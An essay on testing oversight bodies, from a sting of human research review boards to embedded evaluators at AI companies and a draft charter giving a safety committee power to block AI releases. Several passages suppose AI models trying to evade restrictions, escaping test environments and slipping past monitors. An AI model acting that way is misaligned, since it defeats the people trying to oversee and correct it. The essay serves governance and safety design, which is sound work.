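They wrote a plan to test a made-up device that would help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of devices that pose a significant risk. They invented a company whose only address was a mailbox, forged a medical licence and a CV for the researcher, and sent the plan to three commercial IRBs.

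One board asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could follow, then approved the study unanimously. In its minutes, the board described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and the board took this as proof that it needn't assess the risk further. A search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. The plan also mentioned animal tests, which the board never asked to see.

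Of the other two boards, one asked for the results of the animal tests, and the other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would mark incisions. The investigators lacked the expertise to invent convincing answers, so they withdrew. An employee of one board later called the plan "awful", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest he had seen there. Even these boards did not question the forged licence.

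ProPublica identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Coast later said it had thought its members' professional credentials protected the system well. It announced in April 2009 that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

Coast's own records would have looked respectable. The full board had met, kept minutes, asked for a change and voted on a complete file. Only someone who knew in advance that the proposal was dangerous could have seen that the board had failed.

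The investigators also set up a fake IRB, with a website and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to an ongoing trial that involved invasive surgery. HHS registered the fake board. It then approved an assurance from the fake device company, a document that promised to follow federal research rules and named the fake board as the reviewer. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurances a month, and nobody checked whether the information was true. HHS officials replied that a fraud would probably be discovered when the company applied for federal money. But that would not stop a company that wanted only the appearance of federal approval. A regulator that counts how many studies have gone to a board should also check that the board is real.

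The test proved that a dangerous study could get through, but three attempts are too few to show how often this happens. With one failure in three, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The investigators also chose boards whose paperwork looked less burdensome, which may have led them to laxer ones. Since they sent no safe studies, the test couldn't measure how often boards wrongly block them.

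### One study, many boards

Sending the same proposal to several boards can reveal errors even if nobody knows the right answer. Coast and the two other boards disagreed about the same device, so at least one of them was wrong.

The study of 43 veterans' clinics by Green, Lowery and colleagues measured the hours spent on IRB paperwork, but it was also an accidental test of this kind. One site exempted the project from review, 10 gave it a faster review, 31 put it before the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. At least 12 of the 43 sites chose a wrong category, whichever one was correct. The researchers thought the project qualified for the faster review. If so, 33 sites (77%) were wrong.

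In the end, 42 of the 43 sites let the project go ahead. The boards disagreed mainly about how much procedure a harmless study needed, which supports the complaint about mission creep more than the fear that boards block good research outright. Disagreement also gives only a minimum for the number of errors, because the sites would have agreed if all 43 had made the same mistake.

A tester can learn more from this method by changing one detail. The 1980s experiment that found boards more likely to reject politically sensitive proposals did roughly this, varying how sensitive the proposals were. To look for capture, a tester could give a board pairs of proposals with the same flaw, one from an established company and one from a rival. If the board treats the companies alike, each is equally likely to lose when the board passes one proposal in a pair and blocks the other. The probability that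 the rival would lose in all eight of eight such pairs is then ½⁸, or 1 in 256.

### How many planted cases are enough

Even if a board catches all 20 unsafe proposals that a tester plants among its ordinary work, that is too few cases to show that the board misses almost nothing.

Let *m* be the board's true miss rate, the share of unsafe proposals it lets through. If the cases are independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. A board with a high miss rate would need a lot of luck to do that. The usual 95% standard rules out any miss rate that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate still possible is the one for which:

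(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 cases, *m* is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. The board could still be missing one unsafe proposal in seven. To find how many cases would bring the limit under 5%, set *m* to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

The tester therefore needs 59 cases, with no misses.

| Planted unsafe proposals, all caught | The true miss rate could still be |
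| --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

For larger numbers, 3 ÷ *n* is a good approximation. A single miss greatly increases the number of cases needed. A board that catches 19 out of 20 could have a miss rate of almost 22%, and it would need 93 cases with only one miss to bring the limit under 5%. The formula also applies to real decisions. If a committee has approved 30 products and none has caused serious harm, the true rate of harm among its approvals could still be 9.5%.

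A board that blocks everything would pass this test, so the tester has to plant safe proposals as well. If the board approves 59 out of 59 safe proposals, its rate of false blocks is probably below 5%. If it blocks 6 out of 60, the best estimate is 10%, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 20%.

Planting 59 proposals of each kind would add 118 reviews. The earlier organisation considers 40 real proposals a year, so a one-year test would nearly quadruple its work. Spreading the test over five years would add about 60% a year, but by the end the members and their habits may have changed. Testing several boards together takes less work per board but gives only their average, so a board like Coast can go unnoticed among nine careful ones.

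The result also depends on how realistic the cases are, because even a weak board can catch obvious dangers. Old proposals that went wrong make good test cases if the reviewers don't recognise them. Testers should decide beforehand what counts as a catch, because a board may ask a hard question without formally refusing, as two of the boards GAO tested did. Testers also need a reliable way to withdraw an approved proposal before anyone acts on it. The board should know that tests happen, but not when, which may also make it more careful with real cases.

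### Evaluators inside AI companies

Nobody can test a safety committee by submitting 59 fake AI models to it. The most promising substitute is to let outsiders observe from inside the company, which Anthropic and OpenAI both began to arrange in late 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access" in September so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. Their access to internal systems is nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限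 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish | What the company may remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with nearly the same access as the company's risk assessors | Its conclusions, without a company veto | Non-public information |
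| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings | Confidential information |
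| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected alignment tests | Findings about released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's role looks like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two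 of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not already on the approved list.

A developer's right to redact a report may matter more than the evaluator's right to publish it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

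A few weeks earlier, METR had worked under weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. However, those reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. A count of redactions, like a count of vetoes, is hard to interpret without knowing what the evaluators saw.

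METR's independence is also in doubt. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has.

METR has nevertheless been willing to criticise Anthropic's work. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that it had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In both cases, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. A harder test will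 come if METR ever concludes that Anthropic should stop something. As Gyges points out, it would have no power to insist, so METR can advise and inspect but does not hold a veto.

### What they could reveal about a safety committee

A committee can report only on the cases it saw. An evaluator with access to release records and incident logs could list every event that OpenAI's SSC should have heard about, such as the server crash of 4 July, and compare that list with the committee's agendas. Dated messages would show how long the committee's questions delayed a release and what engineers changed as a result.

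The evaluator could also check the evidence that reaches the committee. OpenAI has said that company leadership briefs the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases. With the raw results, the evaluator could see whether a briefing left out a failed test. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests often miss deception, the committee has been deciding on weak evidence, even if the briefings were honest.

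Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. However, the tasks OpenAI has announced cover models, tests and monitors, but not a review of the SSC's decisions. Evaluators might learn that a monitor missed an escape without learning whether anyone told the committee.

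Some of the terms would limit what could be published even if the task were wider. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a manager kept an incident from the SSC. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, which would at least alert readers. Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but can't publish the results, so the public would learn nothing from Transluce about models like the one mainly responsible for the break-in, which OpenAI did not plan to release.

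Transluce will give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This gives the SSC information that management has not filtered, which it badly needed. But the arrangement is poorly suited to judging the SSC itself, because the committee would receive the full criticism and the public a redacted version. An evaluator of the SSC should also send its full report to someone else, perhaps the California Attorney General, who already oversees OpenAI's commitments.

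Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" AI safety is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Evaluators are therefore limited in what they can say about whether the SSC approved the right models. They can much more easily check whether the committee received an incident report, when it received it and what it did next.

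Planted cases could help here after all, because staging an incident takes far less work than building a fake model. METR has helped OpenAI stress-test its monitors, and the two have tentatively agreed to another round. About once a week, an evaluator could have a test program make a harmless unauthorised connection, then check whether the alert reached the people who report to the committee. If the alerts from 59 tests all reached them, the company could be fairly confident that it was losing fewer than 5% of such warnings. The tests would need to vary, since a monitor that reliably catches one trick may still miss a new one.

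## Drafting a charter

Few AI companies have written anything like a safety veto into their rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared 12 developers and found board-level oversight of risk at only three. In most cases the chief executive keeps wide discretion over whether to go ahead.

The model charter below is for a company that brings about 40 proposals a year to a three-person committee, which can stop the release or internal use of an AI system. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warn in *How to design an AI ethics board* that the right design depends heavily on the company. They found that most such boards have 10 to 20 members. Three people can meet at a day's notice, but one member's conflict of interest matters much more than it would on a larger board. The company will also need a policy that sets risk thresholds, for which METR (2025) has put a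 template in the public domain.

### What reaches the committee

> **1. Triggering events.** The company must submit a proposal before it releases an AI system, gives one access to staff, live company systems or the internet, or restarts one after a serious incident. It must also submit one before materially changing a system from the last version the committee reviewed. Calling any of these steps a "test" or "update" does not exempt it. Release software must reject any system that has not completed this procedure. If no member blocks a complete proposal within ten working days, the company may proceed. A system at the company's highest risk threshold also needs written approval from two members.

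The main alternative is to cover only public releases, which means fewer reviews and a trigger that outsiders can see. Covering internal use catches some dangers earlier. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties begin at external release, so if the charter omits internal use, perhaps nobody outside the project will check that use. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) goes further and proposes that an independent board decide whether the company may use a highly capable system internally at all.

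A drafter can find examples of material changes in the EU's code of practice, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The examples include further training, new tools and more computing power when the model runs.

> **2. Permitted grounds.** A member may block only if a system creates an unreasonable risk of death, serious injury, large-scale damage or loss of human control, or if the proposal lacks the evidence needed to judge that risk. The member must describe the danger and any missing evidence. Members may weigh the benefits to users and must allow a margin for faulty tests and failed safeguards.

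A list of named hazards would be easier for engineers to predict, but a definition based on harm covers dangers that nobody listed. The EU code calls for a similar safety margin, partly because tests can understate what a model can do.

> **3. Forbidden grounds.** No member may block or pass a proposal because of the company's profits or reputation, a rival's position, or disapproval of a customer. No member may block the same proposal twice without new evidence. An outside referee, chosen jointly by the company and the committee, rules within two working days on whether the charter allows a stated reason, and the block stands until the referee rules.

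Naming the most likely abuses in this clause lets the referee reject them quickly. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes vetoes over military uses of AI research and also lists what should not trigger a veto. A drafter could leave the clause out, since clause 2 already excludes these abuses and a shorter charter is easier to follow.

> **4. Information.** The committee receives all test results, including failures, and all incident reports at the same time as the company's own staff. It automatically receives alerts about unauthorised access. It may examine any system and question any employee in private. The ten-day clock stops while the company withholds anything a member reasonably requests, and the referee settles disputes about what is reasonable.

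Meta's Oversight Board (2023), which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, has a narrower right under its charter. It can get information "reasonably required" for its decisions. A narrow right protects privacy and saves work, but a broad one helps members who don't know which reports exist. Private interviews matter because, as Schuett and colleagues note, a company can hide important facts in long documents.

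### Blocking and overriding

> **5. Provisional block.** Any member may block a proposal by giving short written reasons. After a serious incident, a member may also stop a system already in use. The block takes effect at once and binds the company, its subsidiaries and its contractors. The company must be able to stop any system within an hour, and must test this ability twice a year.

Requiring two votes from the start would avoid many short delays, but letting one person block a decision gives someone who has spotted a danger time to explain it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would let any worried member of staff trigger a first halt and require increasingly senior approval for longer ones. The twice-yearly test follows *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which treats a power to stop as unproven until someone has used or tested it.

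> **6. Confirmation.** The block lapses after five working days unless a second member confirms it in writing. Within that time, both other members must read the objection and answer it in writing. If either fails to do so, the block lasts up to five more working days.

The sample charter by Sahoo and colleagues allows 30 days and requires five of eight votes. A longer period leaves time for new tests, while a shorter one limits the harm from a mistaken objection.

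> **7. Reasons and lifting.** Within five working days of confirming a block, the members must give the company the permitted ground, their evidence, and the changes or tests that would end the block. When the company responds, the committee has ten working days to decide whether to lift the block, which stays in force until the committee decides. Every block ends after six months unless two members renew it.

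An open-ended block would suit a danger that nobody yet knows how to fix. Stating the conditions for lifting a block in advance makes it harder for the committee to keep adding demands.

> **8. Override.** The company's board may set aside a confirmed block by a two-thirds vote of directors with no financial stake in the company, at least three of whom must vote. They must first hear the objectors and then publish signed reasons. The override takes effect five working days later.

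Schuett and colleagues suggest an easier override, in which the company's board needs only the same majority as the ethics board. That would make a mistaken block easier to correct, but the stricter rule gives more protection against commercial pressure.

### Keeping the committee working

> **9. Publication.** Within 30 days of each decision, including a decision not to block, the committee publishes the dates, the length of the review, any block or override, the ground and the outcome. It may withhold trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but must say that it is withholding information and for how long.

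Annual totals would protect more secrets, but individual entries let outsiders follow what happened after each decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a supervisor's decisions not to act to be recorded and reviewed, because a supervisor can fail by never using its power.

> **10. Staff and money.** The company pays the committee's budget into a separate trust three years ahead. The budget must cover at least three full-time technical reviewers, whom the committee hires. The committee may also hire outside experts at the company's expense. Members' pay never depends on their decisions.

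If each review takes three weeks, 40 reviews a year require 120 weeks of work, or about three people. Borrowing the company's engineers would be cheaper, and they would know the systems better, but the committee's own staff will not have to return to working for managers they have questioned.

Meta funds its Oversight Board several years ahead through a trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies pay into a shared fund, with no contributor providing more than 20%, so the fund would need at least five contributors. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General is a partial precedent for the outside experts, since it lets the Attorney General hire consultants to review certain major changes and bill OpenAI's nonprofit for the cost.

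> **11. Members.** The company's board, its staff and an outside professional body each choose one member for a single four-year term. Only the referee can remove a member, and only for misconduct, an undisclosed conflict of interest or long absence, never for a decision. While any seat is empty, a block by one member needs no confirmation. While all three are empty, no proposal may proceed.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a majority of the other members remove a member. Members are well placed to notice each other's misconduct, but on a committee of three, two could expel a dissenter. The Oversight Board's charter also forbids removing members for their decisions. The rules on empty seats are meant to stop the company from weakening the committee by leaving a seat unfilled.

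> **12. Amendment.** The company signs this charter as a contract with an outside party, such as a state attorney general. Any change needs 60 days' public notice and the consent of that party, the company's board and two committee members. A change does not apply to proposals already submitted. Every three years an outside reviewer recommends whether to keep, change or abolish the committee.

Errors in the charter would be easier to fix if the company's board could amend it alone, but requiring outside consent stops managers from rewriting a rule just before a launch it might block. Amending the charter of Meta's Oversight Board, for example, requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the Oversight Board.

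### Evidence and judgement

Nobody has tested these clauses together. In the table, "evidence" means the record of a real institution supports the main idea, and "judgement" means the idea rests mostly on argument.

| Clause | Main basis | Least certain part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Triggering events | Evidence | Ten working days for a review |
| 2. Permitted grounds | Evidence | How much risk is "unreasonable" |
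| 3. Forbidden grounds | Evidence for the list, judgement for the referee | Whether a referee can rule in two days |
| 4. Information | Evidence | Whether employees will speak freely |
| 5. Provisional block | Judgement, helped by a calculation | Whether one member should be able to stop a system in use |
| 6. Confirmation | Judgement, helped by a calculation | Five working days |
| 7. Reasons and lifting | Evidence | Expiry after six months |
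| 8. Override | Judgement | The two-thirds majority |
| 9. Publication | Judgement | Whether publicity improves decisions |
| 10. Staff and money | Evidence | The number of reviewers |
| 11. Members | Evidence on independence, judgement on empty seats | A single four-year term |
| 12. Amendment | Evidence | The review every three years |

The published guidance is also mostly argument, so it can't settle the uncertain parts. Sahoo and colleagues include a mathematical model in which ethics rules work much better with a veto, but they assume the veto is perfectly enforceable. Rosenbacke and colleagues collect 50 older mechanisms, from referees to quarantine, and call them "principles, not proof".

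### How much delay the charter causes

Suppose the committee has the error rates used earlier, with each member flagging 80% of unsafe proposals and 10% of safe ones. In an average year with 36 safe proposals and 4 unsafe ones, this happens:

| Outcome | Safe proposals | Unsafe proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody blocks | 26.2 | 0.03 |
| One member blocks, and the proposal proceeds after five working days | 8.7 | 0.4 |
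| At least two members block, and the proposal stays blocked | 1.0 | 3.6 |

The lone blocks delay safe proposals by a total of about 44 working days a year. That averages 1.2 days per safe proposal, but the whole delay falls on about a quarter of them. One safe proposal a year stays blocked until the company satisfies the committee or the board overrides it.

In this calculation, the five-day wait prevents no harm, because unsafe proposals that only one member blocks still go ahead afterwards. The wait is useful only if the objector persuades a colleague. Suppose each colleague has a 30% chance of accepting a sound objection and a 5% chance of accepting a mistaken one. A sound objection then gains support 51% of the time and a mistaken one about 10% of the time. False passes fall from 0.42 to 0.22 a year, while false blocks rise from 1.0 to 1.9.

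The provisional block causes about 4.4 extra false blocks for each false pass it prevents, compared with nearly 23 if every lone block were final. Clause 6's duty to read and answer objections therefore matters more than the wait. If no lone objection in the public log has won support after several years, the company should probably drop the provisional block.

### Trial one: a rushed launch with ambiguous evidence

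A rival has just released a new model, and the company wants to launch its own within three weeks. In 200 simulated tasks, the company's model tried to get round its restrictions twice. The engineers blame a fault in the simulation. From a sample this small, the true rate of such attempts could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

One member blocks the launch under clause 2, whose safety margin lets members take the upper end of that range seriously. Managers say each week of delay costs $40 million, but this is irrelevant to the committee under clause 3. If a second member confirms the block, clause 7 requires them to say what would end it. They might ask for a repair followed by 3,000 tasks without another attempt, which would suggest a true rate below about 0.1%. The board can still launch under clause 8, but only if enough directors without a stake in the company sign their names to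 the decision.

The charter fails if the danger is real but the second member isn't convinced. If the evidence is so unclear that each member would flag an unsafe model only half the time, the two-vote rule would let through half of unsafe models, while a rule that let any member block permanently would let through one in eight. By the earlier formula, the stricter rule would then be worthwhile if a false pass were more than about 6 times as harmful as a false block, rather than about 23 times. A drafter who expects ambiguous evidence could let a lone block last until the company has run a specified test.

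The charter could also require the company to state in each proposal what would prove its safety case wrong. The EU code on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires developers to report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. If the company had listed attempts to evade restrictions among those conditions, its engineers would find it harder to dismiss the two attempts.

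### Trial two: a member who wants to protect the company's reputation

If a member blocks the release of a new image generator for fear that it will embarrass the company by drawing crude cartoons of politicians, the referee rejects the block within two working days under clause 3. Managers who share the worry can delay the release in their own names.

A less candid member might say that the proposal lacks evidence on whether people could use the pictures to fake emergency warnings. A fake warning could injure someone, so the referee has to allow the objection. The block then lapses after five working days unless a second member supports it, and clause 3 prevents the first member from repeating it. A member acting alone can delay a proposal by a week, or two if a colleague is slow to answer, but can't stop it.

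Two members who share the fear could do much more, because they could confirm the block on the same pretext and renew it every six months. The company's only quick remedy would be an override. Clause 11 protects the members from removal, because the charter treats an insincere block like any other decision. Readers of the published log might eventually notice that the members' objections always concern embarrassing products. This weakness is probably worth accepting, since a company that could remove members for insincere blocks would be tempted to make that accusation whenever a block was inconvenient.

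### Trial three: a release under another name

Managers might call a new AI agent a "research preview" of an existing product so they can give it to 50,000 customers without a review. Clause 1 applies whatever the agent is called, so the release software should reject it.

They might instead divide the new abilities among ten small updates. Suppose the company counts a rise of five points on a hacking test as a material change, and each update adds two points. Because clause 1 compares each update with the last version the committee reviewed, the third update triggers a review. Similarly, the EU code generally treats the different versions of a model together when addressing risk.

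The clause still depends on people inside the company to run the hacking test, and an engineer who controls the release software may be able to switch off the check. A business partner with its own copy of the model can run it without that software. The charter also leaves out training and sealed tests, so a model that broke out of a test environment could do harm before the company had to submit anything. The committee would get automatic alerts about the breakout, but only once it had begun.

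A company can also ignore its committee openly. Schuett and colleagues describe how Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned. Under clause 11, resignations on that scale would let any remaining member block alone. If no members remained, new releases would halt.

That rule works only if the company obeys it. An ethics board can't physically stop a release, and Schuett and colleagues expect that a company that defied one would, at worst, be liable for breach of contract. A company that expects to earn billions from a launch might decide to pay. The outside party in clause 12 could go to court, but customers might already be using the model by the time a judge ruled.
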